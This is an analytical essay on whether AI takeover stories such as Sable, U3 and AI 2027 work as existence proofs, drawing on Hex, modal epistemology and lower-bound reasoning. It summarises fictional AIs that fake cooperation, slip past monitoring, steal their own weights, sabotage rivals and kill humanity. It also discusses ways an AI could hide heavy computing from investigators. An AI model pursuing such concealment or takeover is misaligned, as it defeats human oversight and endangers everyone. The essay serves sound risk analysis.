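# AI takeover stories as existence proofs: what a concrete catastrophe scenario shows, and what follows when one of its steps fails

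## What AI takeover stories are and what their authors say they show

An AI takeover story describes, step by step, how an AI system could gain control over humanity or destroy it. People who worry about advanced AI usually tell such stories alongside a more abstract argument, which is roughly that developers may one day build a superintelligence, meaning an AI that substantially surpasses humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They add that nobody knows how to make sure such a system would want what people want, and that if it wanted something else, people would lose the resulting conflict. Many readers can follow this argument and still not see how a program on a server, with no body, could defeat eight billion people. A takeover story describes one way this might happen.

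How much such a story is worth as evidence depends on what its author claims for it. Some authors offer a forecast, a statement of what will happen or how probable it is, which others can score against events. Other authors make only an existence claim, that at least one workable route (a complete sequence of steps) leads to the outcome, without saying how likely anyone is to take it. For example, a locksmith who forces a kitchen window in front of the owner has shown that a burglar could get in, but not that anyone will burgle the house this year or that a burglar would choose the kitchen.

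The locksmith has also set a lower bound, meaning a level of capability or success that the agent would reach or exceed. If he needed two minutes, a more skilled burglar needs two minutes or less. Some takeover stories include a similar claim, that a superintelligence would find a plan at least as good as the author's.

### Four stories

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave an early and much-quoted example in a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*. He imagines an AI that thinks a million times faster than a human. It works out how proteins fold, gets some made to order, and uses them as a first step towards molecular nanotechnology, which is machinery that builds things, including copies of itself, out of individual atoms and molecules. This takes about a week. After that, events move at the AI's speed, and nobody can oppose it.

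"Of course this whole scenario is strictly something I am thinking of," Yudkowsky writes of this plot, adding that he might come up with something better if he had the 19,500 years of thinking time that the AI would get out of that one week. He names a few other approaches that could work instead, then says that he doesn't know, because he isn't that smart. He wants the reader to remember the general approach of combining small capabilities into larger ones: "If one path is blocked, you choose another". The chapter also gives a separate reason for imagining so powerful an AI, which is that Yudkowsky treats absolute power as a conservative engineering assumption. If a design would hurt people once the AI had magical powers, the design is faulty, whether or not any AI ever gets such powers.

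Yudkowsky's essay *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022) gives a shorter and more lethal scenario. An AI with internet access uses ordinary commercial services, and a human helper who doesn't know who he is working for, to obtain a crude nanofactory. The factory builds better machines, which multiply, spread around the planet unnoticed and kill everyone at the same moment. Yudkowsky calls this his "lower-bound model" of how a sufficiently powerful intelligence would kill everyone if it did not want to avoid doing so. He says he usually picks nanotechnology because others have already analysed in some detail what is physically possible with it, and "those lower bounds are sufficient to carry the point". His broader point is that a sufficiently powerful mind with a reasonable channel for affecting the world would not find it hard to become independent of human infrastructure and then overpower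 it. Critics have disputed the nanotechnology at length, but the term "lower-bound" implies Yudkowsky's answer, which is that the plan is the least he would expect of such an opponent.

The third story stays closer to the AI industry as it is. Joshua Clymer (2025), in *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 years*, starts from the computer-using AI models of early 2025. An AI company trains a much stronger successor, U3, by having the system repeatedly improve itself. U3 soon automates most of the company's research. Some people there worry that they can no longer read its internal reasoning, but competition with other firms and countries is intense, and the worry changes little. Meanwhile, U3 acquires goals of its own while appearing cooperative, becomes superintelligent and secretly takes control of the company's computer systems. Clymer, who works on AI safety, says explicitly that the story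 is not a prediction, so he will not have been proved wrong if nothing of the kind has happened by early 2027, when his two years run out.

The longest of the four takes up the middle part of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the same institute. SuperSummary's study guide sets out the full plot. The company Galvanic trains a model, Sable, and leaves it running overnight on hard mathematical problems. Its reasoning drifts into a form that Galvanic's monitoring systems no longer recognise. Sable concludes that it could get more done without its constraints, and it arranges its thoughts so that the next round of training will carry its plan into every later copy. Galvanic then sells those copies to businesses. The copies coordinate, steal the file that contains the model, gather money and computing power, and sabotage rival AI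 projects. Sable later creates a pandemic that leaves humanity short of workers and dependent on AI for medicine, and robots fill the empty jobs. Sable makes itself superintelligent only after this, three years after the start. It then drives humanity extinct, probably deliberately, though Yudkowsky and Soares allow that extinction might be a side effect of industry on a planetary scale.

For most of the plot, the AI is less than a superintelligence. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) describes it as being at about the level of a "moderately genius human", except that it can copy itself, thinks faster and never rests. A reader who doubts that superintelligence is near, or that it would be as strong as people say, therefore can't dismiss the whole plot for that reason.

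In a coda, Yudkowsky and Soares describe the story's technical details, the company's precautions and Sable's strategy as speculative illustration. But they offer the ending as a prediction: if development continues as a competitive race, humanity has no chance. They compare the situation to a game against Stockfish, a chess program that beats every human player. Nobody can say in advance which moves it will make, but, in their words, "That you will lose is, ultimately, an easy call". They use "hard call" for a path that nobody can foresee and "easy call" for an outcome that they think anyone should foresee.

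### Why the Sable story takes the path it does

In the book's online supplement, under the heading *Why did you pick this setup?*, Yudkowsky and Soares answer, "Because it's plausible and easy to write." They set the story in the near future mainly for convenience. They are unsure when anything like it might happen, but a later setting would have required them to invent many details about the years in between, each of which could be wrong and would distract readers.

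They expect the real future to be full of messy, contingent events, many of which readers would refuse to believe in a story. Someone describing social media, globalisation and obesity to a listener in 1925 would first have had to overturn the listener's whole picture of the world. So they wrote a tidier story, which they call "more plausible, and thus less realistic". How believable a story feels is different from how probable it is, and by their own account they accepted a less probable story to get a more believable one.

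The page then lists other ways a similar story could begin. A breakthrough in memory or learning might yield AIs that are more generally intelligent than any before. Progress might stall for years until a new algorithm restarts it. Or, without any breakthrough, AI might spread through more and more of the economy until AIs acting together could cut humans out. Yudkowsky and Soares write that ten or a hundred stories would have been more convincing than one, but that they had neither the time nor the space. They invite sceptics to write an equally detailed story in which things go well, and report that in their experience such stories rely on an AI that is unrealistically easy to align or unrealistically weak. Both judgements come from the first part of the book, and they write that the "arguments in Part I are what ultimately carry the case".

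If that is right, refuting the Sable plot does not refute the book, and the plot adds little evidence for the book's prediction. A reader who skipped Part I and was persuaded by the story would then believe the conclusion for a reason that the book's authors do not endorse.

### Why a detailed story is improbable

A companion page, *Resources for Part II*, repeats that the scenario "isn't a prediction." It explains that each choice in the writing may seem plausible by itself, but the particular path becomes very unlikely after a fairly small number of choices.

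The arithmetic is short. To find the probability that every step of a story happens, one multiplies the probability of the first step by the probability of the second given the first, then by the probability of the third given the first two, and so on:

P(all *n* steps) = P(step 1) × P(step 2 | step 1) × … × P(step *n* | all earlier steps)

A story can be unlikely as a whole even when a reader would find each of its steps plausible. If a story has ten steps, and each has a 90% chance of happening once the earlier ones have, the whole story has about a 35% chance of happening (0.9 to the tenth power). If two of those steps have a 50% chance instead, the total falls to about 11%. The steps need not be independent, because each probability already assumes that the earlier steps have happened.

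An outcome is conjunctive if many things must all happen, and disjunctive if any one of several things is enough. A single route is conjunctive, so the product of its steps' probabilities shrinks as the story gets longer. Parts of the Sable plot are disjunctive, though. Yudkowsky and Soares give several ways Sable might steal its own model file and several ways it might get computing power, and the plot needs only one of each. Much of the disagreement between the book's defenders and its critics is about whether takeover as a whole is conjunctive or disjunctive. The 11% in the example is the probability of one route, so the outcome is at least that likely, and it may be a good deal likelier if other routes also lead to it.

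### A story offered as a forecast

*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, reads like the other stories and follows a fictional company called OpenBrain. AIs learn to automate coding and then AI research, and China steals OpenBrain's best model. During 2027 the AIs improve themselves until they are superintelligent, and staff notice signs that the AIs are working against them. A committee of government and company officials then votes on whether to slow down. In one ending, the company races on. The AIs shape their successors to share their goals, come to run the economy and the government, and kill almost everyone with a biological weapon in 2030. In the other, the company slows down for a few months and switches to a safer way of building AI, which works.

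The difference lies in what the authors say about it. The summary on their website, which Manuel reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum, opens with "We predict" and describes the scenario as "our best guess about what that might look like". Eli Lifland, one of the main authors, was more exact in episode 50 of the podcast AXRP (2026). He said the team aimed for a story that was "as plausible as possible" given how much detail it contained. On the main points, such as timing, misalignment and government involvement, they tried to write what they thought most likely. Then they filled in details, knowing that each was improbable. For example, they had to give the AIs a definite goal, and they chose to have the AIs value for their own sake things that would be useful for almost any goal. Lifland recalled giving that goal a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%, which means the whole story, read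 literally, can be at most 20% likely.

Lifland also pointed out that a writer can't escape the problem by choosing the most likely event at every turn. If there is a 3% chance each month of something very strange happening, a story that always picks the most likely outcome will contain no strange events, even though the chance of getting through three years without one is only about a third. He thought *AI 2027* had probably erred in this direction and should have included more wild events, even though critics could have singled out each one.

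The second ending was partly a hedge. The authors thought the race ending more likely, but they worried that publishing it alone would make them seem more confident than they were. Many readers thought them more confident anyway. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, published in January 2026, the AI Futures Project objected to newspaper reports that the authors had confidently predicted AI milestones for 2027. When the scenario came out, they considered 2027 one of the most likely single years for AGI, meaning an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. But the dates by which they gave even odds of AGI were later, 2028 for the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, and 2031 for Lifland. By January 2026 those dates had moved to the end of 2030 and the start of 2035.

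Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, compared the *AI 2027* scenario's predictions for 2025 with what had happened and found that progress was running at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. Two months later, the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved both authors' AGI dates about a year and a half earlier, largely because coding agents had improved faster than the two had expected. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, estimated that progress was running at 70–90% of the scenario's pace.

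A larger jump came on November 10, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They mean, roughly, AI that a company would rather rely on alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028. Their largest single piece of evidence was a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, on the pace of progress at the AI company Anthropic. They read it as implying that AI had already sped up that progress to 1.7 times its historical pace, five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a speed-up by November had been under 4% even in the most aggressive version of their model.

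This is how people treat a forecast. They compare it with events, judge how well it did, and revise its numbers. Nobody can grade the Sable story this way, and its authors never asked anyone to. But nearly all the grading so far concerns how fast AI improves, along with things like revenue and computing power. The takeover in *AI 2027* comes between 2028 and 2030. A good record on the early chapters makes the later ones somewhat more credible, but it is only weak evidence about what AIs will want or whether people would fail to stop them.

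A story can also help people compare safety measures, and for that it need not be a forecast or a demonstration. In July 2026 Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, published *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* on the blog Windows on Theory. He supposes that the arrival of AGI has gone very badly and works back to what might have caused it. He considers several scenarios because a measure that helps against one may make another worse. For example, if governments restrict the best models to a few trusted users, they may prevent some misuse, but they also concentrate power, and in another of his scenarios a small group seizes control. Loss of control to AI is only one of his five families of scenario. He guesses that a bad outcome would more likely be a "hot mess" with no single cause, and sketches one in which job losses, a terrorist attack that uses AI, and secret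 government projects push two countries towards a first strike.

Barak judges the takeover stories by how realistic they are. He finds *AI 2027* much more realistic than Sable because it depends less on a sudden jump in capability and more on a series of gradually stronger systems inside believable institutions. But he considers even *AI 2027* less likely than he once might have, given what researchers have learned about current models, and he expects there would be warning signs. Realism is the right test for his purpose, because someone deciding what to guard against wants to know which failures are likely enough to justify the effort.

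It is less clear that the test is fair to Yudkowsky or Clymer, who never said that their plots were likely. Critics of these stories tend to pick out a step and argue that it could not happen as told. That is a straightforward objection to a forecast, but its force is harder to judge when the author has said from the start that he would choose another path if the first one failed. This leaves open what a takeover story proves when its author disclaims any prediction, and what is left of the proof when one of the steps turns out to be wrong.

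## What it takes for a story to prove that something is possible

An author who offers a story as evidence but disclaims any prediction is making an existence claim. Mathematicians prove such claims in two ways. A constructive proof gives an example, called a witness. To prove that there is a prime between 20 and 30, one can point to 23 and check that no smaller number except 1 divides it. A non-constructive proof shows that an example must exist without producing one. In any group of 367 people, at least two share a birthday because there are only 366 possible dates, but this argument doesn't identify them.

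A takeover story resembles a constructive proof, which shows that something exists by giving an example. Here the example is the AI's plan. The story usually comes with an abstract argument that a sufficiently capable opponent would find some way to win. This argument is closer to a non-constructive proof, which shows that something exists without giving an example. Critics need different objections for each. In the game of Hex, for instance, there is a proof that the first player has a winning strategy, but it doesn't provide the strategy. Showing that a particular strategy fails would not refute that proof.

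### Hex

Hex is a board game played on a rhombus of hexagonal cells, usually eleven to a side. Two players take turns placing a stone on any empty cell, and each tries to join one pair of opposite sides with an unbroken chain. *Optimal Play in Hex on Finite and Infinite Boards* (Casco, Pacifico and Sanhueza, 2026) gives a winning strategy for the first player, Blue, on a board with three cells to a side. Blue starts in the centre. That stone can then be linked to each of Blue's two sides through either of two empty cells. Whenever Red takes one cell of a pair, Blue takes the other, so Red can't block either link and Blue wins with a chain of three stones. The strategy is a witness, meaning a concrete example that proves a winning strategy exists, and anyone can check it against every reply.

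Nobody has published such a strategy for the usual board. By 2013, computer searches had settled every opening on boards up to 9×9 and a single opening on the 10×10 board. Yet a short argument, usually credited to the mathematician John Nash, proves that the first player can force a win on a board of any size, provided its sides are equal:

1. A full board always contains a winning chain for exactly one player, so the game cannot end in a draw.
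2. The game is finite, involves no luck, and hides nothing from either player. Ernst Zermelo proved in 1913 that in any such game without draws, one of the players has a winning strategy, meaning a rule for choosing moves that wins whatever the opponent does.
3. Suppose the second player has it. Then the first player can put a stone anywhere, ignore it, and from then on play as if second, using the same strategy. If the strategy ever calls for the cell where the ignored stone lies, the first player puts another stone anywhere. An extra stone never hurts.
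4. Both players would then have a winning strategy, which is impossible. So the second player doesn't have one, and the first player does.

This argument includes no particular opening or reply. Casco and colleagues complain that the theorem guarantees a strategy while "offering not the slightest hint of how to actually play it".

Now suppose that someone publishes a winning strategy for the 11×11 board and a rival finds a reply that beats it. The published strategy no longer proves that the first player can force a win, because a constructive proof holds only if its example works. But the first player can still force a win, since Nash's argument never relied on that strategy. Without Nash's argument, the question would be open, because the failure of one strategy does not show that no other strategy wins.

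Someone who wants to overturn Nash's result has to attack a general premise instead. Hamkins and Leonessi (2023), in *Infinite Hex Is a Draw*, point out that the argument works only if the board is suitably symmetric and extra stones are never a disadvantage. They then extend the game to an infinite board, where each player tries to connect two opposite directions "at infinity". Some ways of filling this board leave neither player with a winning chain, so the first step of the argument fails. They prove that each player can stop the other from winning, so the first player has no winning strategy on that board.

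Yudkowsky argues that a blocked AI would choose another path. This argument is non-constructive, so refuting his nanotechnology plot does not refute it. But it needs a general premise, roughly that a much more capable agent nearly always has another path, and nobody has proved this the way Nash proved his theorem. An author can legitimately fall back on the argument when a step of the plot fails, but then has to defend the premise.

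### Four senses of "possible"

Hex has exact rules, so it is clear what it means for a player to be able to win. Outside games, the meaning of "possible" depends on what the speaker holds fixed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemology of Modality* (2007) calls something logically possible if it is consistent with the laws of logic, and physically possible if it is consistent with the laws of nature. Narrower kinds of possibility depend on the technology people have, or on one person's abilities and circumstances. Whatever a particular person can do in practice is also physically possible, and whatever is physically possible is also logically possible, but the reverse does not hold in either case.

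Suppose a fugitive in Rome wants to be in New York within three hours. The idea contains no contradiction, and physics allows it, since the trip requires a speed of only about 2,300 kilometres an hour. It is also possible with some technology, because some military aircraft have flown faster than that. But the fugitive can't do it tonight without such an aircraft and with pursuers watching the airports.

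To prove that a takeover is possible, a story must show that a particular agent could carry out the plan at a particular time, against opponents who respond. Much of the evidence people cite for these stories supports a weaker claim. For example, the analyses of nanotechnology that Yudkowsky relies on concern what physics allows. Even if they are right, an AI with an internet connection might not be able to get the machines built before someone stopped it.

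Critics can make the opposite mistake by objecting that no laboratory can build a nanofactory. This shows that the technology doesn't exist yet, but in the story the AI is supposed to develop it. For the objection to work, the critic has to explain why the AI couldn't do so with the time and equipment the story allows.

### The argument in four premises

With that sense of "possible" fixed, a takeover story amounts to an argument with four premises:

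1. Each step of the plan is possible.
2. The steps are possible together, in the order and the time that the story gives them.
3. The AI could carry them out, which means it has or could get the necessary knowledge, skill and access.
4. The defenders' responses would not stop it.

If all four premises are true, at least one workable route exists. The first is logically redundant, because steps that are possible together are also possible one by one. It is still worth listing because authors tend to defend their plots one step at a time, and critics tend to attack them the same way.

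The premise about the AI's ability is easy to overlook, but even a sound proof that a route exists would not show that a particular AI could find it. Anyone with working fingers can turn the dial of a safe to the right numbers, but a burglar who doesn't know the combination can open it only by luck. Similarly, the first player in Hex has a winning strategy on a 19×19 board, but nobody can deliberately follow it because nobody knows what it is. There is also little hope of a general shortcut. Stefan Reisch proved that working out who can win from an arbitrary Hex position is PSPACE-complete, and no known method for such problems stays fast as they get larger. A story has an advantage over the abstract argument because its author has already found the plan.

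Hamkins and Leonessi's paper also illustrates the premise about the defenders. It opens with a picture of a small game between the two of them, which Blue won. Red moved first and so could have forced a win, but played badly. The game shows that Blue can win if Red makes a mistake. Proving that Blue could win whatever Red did would require a strategy that beats every reply, and Blue has no such strategy in this game.

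Whoever writes a takeover story chooses both the AI's actions and the humans' responses, so the plan may succeed only because the humans are written as fools. A reasonable standard is that the plan should beat the responses competent defenders might well make, given what they would know at the time, and that the author should explain why the obvious countermeasures failed or came too late. Requiring the plan to beat every conceivable response would be too strict, since real governments and companies make mistakes. Clymer tries to provide such an explanation by citing competition as the reason the company doesn't act on its staff's worries. Yudkowsky's 2022 scenario hardly needs one, because nobody notices anything until everyone is dying. Its argument depends almost entirely on whether an AI could really do all the earlier work unseen.

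### When each step is possible but the plan is not

In *Van Inwagen's modal skepticism* (2010), Peter Hawke proposed showing that a controversial thing is possible by deriving it from several claims, each less controversial than the thing itself. The philosopher Daniel Dohrn objects in *Modal Epistemology Made Concrete* that each claim may be possible taken alone, "but nothing follows for their conjunction." Similarly, a car boot may have room for a beach umbrella or a beach chair but not both.

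In takeover stories, the likeliest place for this problem is between a step that needs secrecy and a step that uses resources conspicuously. Suppose a plot has an AI working unnoticed for two years, and during those years it does an enormous amount of computing. Both halves are easy to believe. To test them together, let *R* be the total computing the plan needs, *c* the most the AI can use at one time without anyone investigating, and *T* the time it has. The plan works only if

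*R* ≤ *c* × *T*

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that the plan needs 12,000 machine-months of computing and that someone will investigate if the AI uses more than 100 machines at once. In 24 months, the AI can use at most 2,400 machine-months without being noticed, a fifth of what it needs. It could either stay hidden for those two years or finish the computing in that time, but not both.

The author can repair the plot, but every repair adds something to defend:

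- The AI could take ten years instead of two. The defenders then have ten years to improve their monitoring, and a rival AI may appear in the meantime.
- It could split the work among five separate operations, provided nobody connects them.
- It could hide the computing inside a business that has a good reason for it, provided nobody in the business looks closely.
- It could leave the heavy computing until secrecy no longer matters. In that case the secret part of the plan has to succeed with only 2,400 machine-months.

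The published stories use versions of these repairs. Clymer's U3 takes over the systems of an AI company, where heavy computing is normal. In Yudkowsky's 2022 scenario, nothing conspicuous happens until it is too late to respond. Sable's robots fill jobs left empty by the pandemic, so people have reason to welcome them. None of these plots is obviously inconsistent, but a reader should check how the steps fit together as carefully as the steps themselves. For example, whatever hid an early step may be gone by the time a later step depends on it. Another warning sign is a plot in which people are careless whenever the AI needs to hide and efficient whenever it needs something built. A critic who shows that the steps can't all happen together has refuted the story as an existence proof, even if each step is possible by itself.

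### Explaining how something could happen

Some stories about how something could happen aren't meant to prove that it could. In the mid-twentieth century, the philosopher Carl Hempel held that to explain an event is to show that it had to happen, given the laws of nature and the circumstances. William Dray replied in *Laws and Explanation in History* (1957) that some explanations aim only to show how something could have happened when it seemed impossible. If a cat turns up in the garden although its owner had shut every door, an open bathroom window explains how it could have got out. The window doesn't show that the cat had to leave, or even that it left that way.

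Philosophers call these "how-possibly" explanations. Dray thought they could be complete, while others have treated them as unfinished versions of ordinary explanations. Much of the later work concerns scientific models, and the volume *Modeling the Possible* collects studies of how scientists use models to explore possibilities and justify claims about them. In the nineteenth century, for example, the biologist Wilhelm His built simple physical models of how an animal embryo develops. If such a model takes on the right shape when bent or pressed, that is some evidence that mechanical forces could shape an embryo. It is good evidence only if the model resembles living tissue in the relevant respects, and even then the embryo might get its shape in some other way.

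*How to Explain How-Possibly* argues that any satisfactory account of how-possibly explanations must separate showing that something is possible from explaining how it is possible. Readers of takeover stories may want either. Someone who accepts that a superintelligence would win but can't picture how wants an explanation, and a sketch with gaps may be enough. Someone who doubts that an AI could win at all wants a demonstration, and for that reader any gap might hide a step that fails. It would be a mistake to judge a story adequate by the first reader's standard and then use it to persuade the second.

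### Van Inwagen's transparent iron

The philosopher Peter van Inwagen argued in a 1998 paper, "Modal Epistemology", that people are far too ready to accept a story as proof that something is possible. One of his examples is transparent iron. Suppose a philosopher tries to show that it is possible by imagining a Nobel Prize ceremony. The laureate thanks those who supported the long search for transparent iron, then holds up something that looks like glass, and the crowd cheers. Van Inwagen denies that the philosopher has imagined a world with transparent iron. As the *Precis of Van Inwagen's "Modal Epistemology"* (2021) explains, the scientists in that scene could be playing a joke or committing fraud. To do better, the philosopher would have to imagine the structure of the metal in about as much detail as physicists use when they try to explain superconductivity.

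In *Moderate Modal Skepticism*, Strohminger and Yli-Vakkuri reduce van Inwagen's case to two premises. The first, which van Inwagen took from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, is that the only way to learn for oneself that some untrue thing is possible is to imagine it in enough detail. The second is that nobody can imagine things remote from everyday life in that much detail. Van Inwagen accepts that a table could have stood two feet to the left, and that John F. Kennedy could have died of natural causes. He compares judgements about possibility to eyesight, which people can trust at close range but which misled them for centuries about the distance of the stars.

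Van Inwagen also offers an explanation of why the mistake is so common. If a description contains a contradiction, the thing it describes is impossible, and people wrongly infer that a description without a contradiction must describe something possible. He compares them to someone whose map labels some islands "uninhabitable" but doesn't claim to label every uninhabitable island. It would be foolish for that person to conclude that people could live on all the others.

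Van Inwagen was writing about whether souls could exist without bodies and whether there could be a perfect being, and he had in mind a much broader kind of possibility than a takeover story needs. This makes the problem worse for the stories, because a plot that can't show that something is possible in the broad sense can't show that a particular AI could do it against opposition. A sentence such as "the AI designs a nanofactory and has it built" may persuade a reader in the same way the Nobel ceremony does. The reader pictures a laboratory, a parcel and a glass vial, but these details don't establish whether the contents of the vial would work.

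### How much detail is enough

One objection is that van Inwagen's demand would rule out nearly every claim that something is possible. Heimir Geirsson points out that nobody can fully imagine Kennedy's natural death either, since that would mean working out how American history would have gone and whether Jackie would still have married Onassis. If a scenario with missing details can't show that something is possible, then people don't know that Kennedy could have died of natural causes, which is absurd.

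Strohminger and Yli-Vakkuri object to van Inwagen's underlying assumption that to call something possible is to say that there is a complete possible world in which it is true. They think it far from obvious that such worlds exist. Even if such worlds do exist, they see no reason why anyone should have to know about the world before knowing the possibility. They prefer Timothy Williamson's account, in which one supposes that the thing is true, works out what would follow, and accepts it as possible if a thorough search turns up no contradiction. But this account leads them to partly agree with van Inwagen, because the further a supposition is from how things actually are, the fewer known facts one can carry over into it, and the harder it is to search thoroughly. They conclude that remote possibilities are harder to know than everyday ones, but not that they are unknowable.

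Dohrn's reply is the most useful one for a reader of takeover stories, because he keeps the demand for detail and says when one may stop adding it. He starts from Yablo's point that one can imagine a tiger with a definite number of stripes without imagining any particular number. Dohrn proposes that one may leave a detail unspecified in this way when the imagined situation is similar enough to things that have really happened. People move tables all the time and the molecules never prevent it, so one can imagine moving a table without describing its molecules. Nor does one need Kennedy's medical records to imagine him dying of natural causes, since most of his contemporaries did.

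Van Inwagen also said that nobody knows whether a naturally purple cow is possible, because nobody has worked out the genetics. Dohrn answers with mandrills, primates whose skin shows bright colours from red to blue. If one mammal could evolve such colours, it is somewhat more credible that another could too, even if nobody can write out the genes. He doesn't claim that this settles the matter.

A takeover story can cover a step in one sentence if people already do the same thing, such as hiring a contractor online who never learns who the client is. If the AI builds self-copying machines out of made-to-order proteins, the story has to describe a mechanism, because that is quite different from anything engineers have done. Persuasion falls somewhere in between. Con artists regularly find someone they can fool, which is a good precedent if the plot needs only one gullible helper, but not if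 it needs a particular suspicious official. The precedent also has to fit the circumstances. The fact that people do something easily when nobody is looking for it is weak evidence that an AI could do it once people are on alert.

A story has enough detail when everything it leaves out, within the steps or in how one leads to the next, closely resembles something that people or machines have already done in similar circumstances. Where the detail goes matters more than how much there is, so a two-page plan could meet this standard even if a novel didn't. Company names, dates and dialogue make a story vivid, but they don't help to show that the plan would work.

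This standard is imprecise because there is no agreed way to measure similarity. Dohrn cites John Maynard Keynes, who asked whether a book bound in red morocco is more like one in blue morocco or one in red calf. Dohrn also accepts that which precedents seem close depends on what a person already believes. This probably explains some of the disagreement about takeover stories. A reader who thinks of a superintelligence as a large team of very fast engineers will treat the whole history of engineering as precedent. Another reader may think the hard part of engineering is slow trial and error with physical materials, which fast thinking doesn't replace. That reader will find the same history much weaker support for the plot. The two could agree about every sentence in the story and still disagree about whether it shows that the plan could work.

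### Possibilities that nobody has proved or ruled out

Many plots will fail this test even though no one has shown that they are impossible. People responsible for safety still have to decide what to do about those plots.

Climate scientists also have to justify claims about what is possible. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people know how probable the outcomes are, from uncertainty, where they know at most which outcomes are possible. The philosopher Gregor Betz argues in *What's the worst case?* (2010) that nobody can reliably assign probabilities to the behaviour of some systems, including the global climate. Forecasters must then make what he calls possibilistic predictions, which state only what could happen, and they need some way to justify them, especially when they name a worst case. If they count as possible everything that nobody has refuted, they will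 have to include even transparent iron, but if they count only what someone has shown to be possible, they will miss dangers that nobody has worked through yet.

*Fallacies in Scenario Reasoning* (Betz, 2016) describes mistakes people make when planning with scenarios. Some put numbers on uncertainties without good grounds. Others underestimate the range of what could happen or neglect possibilities that matter. A government that prepared only for the Sable plot would make the second kind of mistake, and so would a critic who refuted the plot and concluded there was nothing to prepare for.

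Someone deciding what to guard against can sort the steps of a plot into those shown to be possible, those shown to be impossible, and those still open. A plot with an open step is not an existence proof, but it may still warrant some precaution. Hopster, who writes about precaution under climate uncertainty, reports that scholars of the precautionary principle agree at least that a threat must be a realistic possibility before it warrants precaution. A plot whose open steps all have fairly close precedents could reasonably count as realistic even if its author hasn't proved that it would work. If nobody can connect a step to anything that has ever happened, the author needs some other argument for that step before asking anyone to prepare for the plot.

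## The argument that a human-written plan sets a lower bound

Yudkowsky's description of his nanotechnology plot as a "lower-bound model" goes further than an existence claim. It rests on this argument:

1. The plan in the story would work.
2. An agent more capable than the author could also find the plan and carry it out.
3. The agent would use that plan unless it had another one at least as good.

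So if such an agent tried to take over, it would succeed at least as often as the plan would.

Few plans are certain to work, so let *V*(*a*) be the probability that a plan *a* succeeds, let *A* be the set of plans the agent could carry out, and let *p* be the author's plan. If *p* is in *A*, then

max *V*(*a*), over all plans *a* in *A*, ≥ *V*(*p*)

Having more plans to choose from can't lower the best plan's chance of success. Suppose the author's plan has a 40% chance. If the agent also has a plan with a 70% chance, it will use that one. If all its other ideas are worse, it still has the 40% plan.

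The argument assumes that the agent can tell good plans from bad ones. Suppose its estimate of a plan's chance of success may be off by up to 10 percentage points. It might rate both the author's 40% plan and a 20% plan at 30%, and then pick the 20% plan. In general, if the estimates are off by at most *e*, the chosen plan's chance of success is at most 2*e* below that of the author's plan. The agent also needs every skill that the plan uses, and being more capable on average is not enough. An AI that designs proteins very well but can't keep up a lie over the telephone can't carry out a plan that needs both.

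A sufficiently capable agent might well meet these conditions, so the remaining question is whether the plan would work. If one of its steps can't happen, *V*(*p*) is zero and so is the lower bound, which is true of any agent. The author would then have to rely on the non-constructive argument that capable agents find a way. Doubt about the plan also lowers the bound. If there is a 50% chance that the plan is sound, and a sound plan would succeed 80% of the time, the lower bound is 40%.

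*V*(*p*) also depends on what counts as the plan working. A post by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI, quotes Yudkowsky's line about everyone on Earth falling over dead within the same second, and points out that an AI that did this in something like today's society would probably doom itself too. A plan can therefore defeat humans without the AI winning, and an AI that wanted to survive wouldn't choose such a plan. Yudkowsky's scenario in *AGI Ruin* addresses this by having the AI become independent of human infrastructure before it strikes. But the nanomachinery then has to replace human industry as well as kill people, and *V*(*p*) is the probability that it does both.

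### Exploratory engineering

Yudkowsky defends the physics of his plan with a method that the engineer Eric Drexler named exploratory engineering. Exploratory engineers design something to learn what a future manufacturing process could produce, rather than to make it, as ordinary engineers do (LessWrong wiki, *Exploratory Engineering*, 2010).

Drexler's standard example, quoted in Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler*, is the rocket. In the early twentieth century nobody had the metalworking techniques to build a large space vehicle. But physicists understood rocket propulsion, and engineers could estimate how strong and heavy a large aluminium structure would be, so people who studied the matter could be confident that a multistage rocket could reach orbit.

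The central calculation is short. The Russian rocket pioneer Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published it in 1903:

Δ*v* = *u* × ln(*m*₀ / *m*₁)

Here Δ*v* is the speed the rocket gains, *u* is the speed of its exhaust, *m*₀ is its mass at launch and *m*₁ is its mass once the fuel is gone. Getting to orbit takes a Δ*v* of about 9.4 kilometres a second, including losses to gravity and air resistance. Burning hydrogen with oxygen gives an exhaust speed of about 4.4 kilometres a second, so the rocket must weigh about 8.5 times as much at launch as when empty, which is hard but not absurd. With gunpowder, whose exhaust speed is roughly 1 kilometre a second, the ratio would be about 12,000.

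Exploratory engineers can't test their designs, so they allow generous safety margins. If the hydrogen exhaust turns out 10% slower than the designer assumed, the required ratio rises from 8.5 to about 10.7, and a design that allowed for 12 would still reach orbit. Such margins can make a design bulky or inefficient, but that doesn't matter because nobody has to build or sell it. If even a clumsy version would work, later engineers with better tools should be able to do at least as well, which is why the result is a lower bound.

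Some steps in takeover stories have a margin for error. For most of its story, Sable is weaker than the AI its authors worry about, and it has several ways to steal its own model file. The nanotechnology in Yudkowsky's 2022 scenario may also have a margin, but only in what the finished machines could do, not in getting them built in secret.

One way to look for a margin is to ask how much worse a step could go before the plot failed. If the laboratory work in Yudkowsky's one-week plot from 2008 took a hundred times as long, the AI would need nearly two years. It might still succeed, but it could no longer count on finishing before anyone could respond. Takeover stories rarely include an estimate of how much delay or bad luck their plots can withstand.

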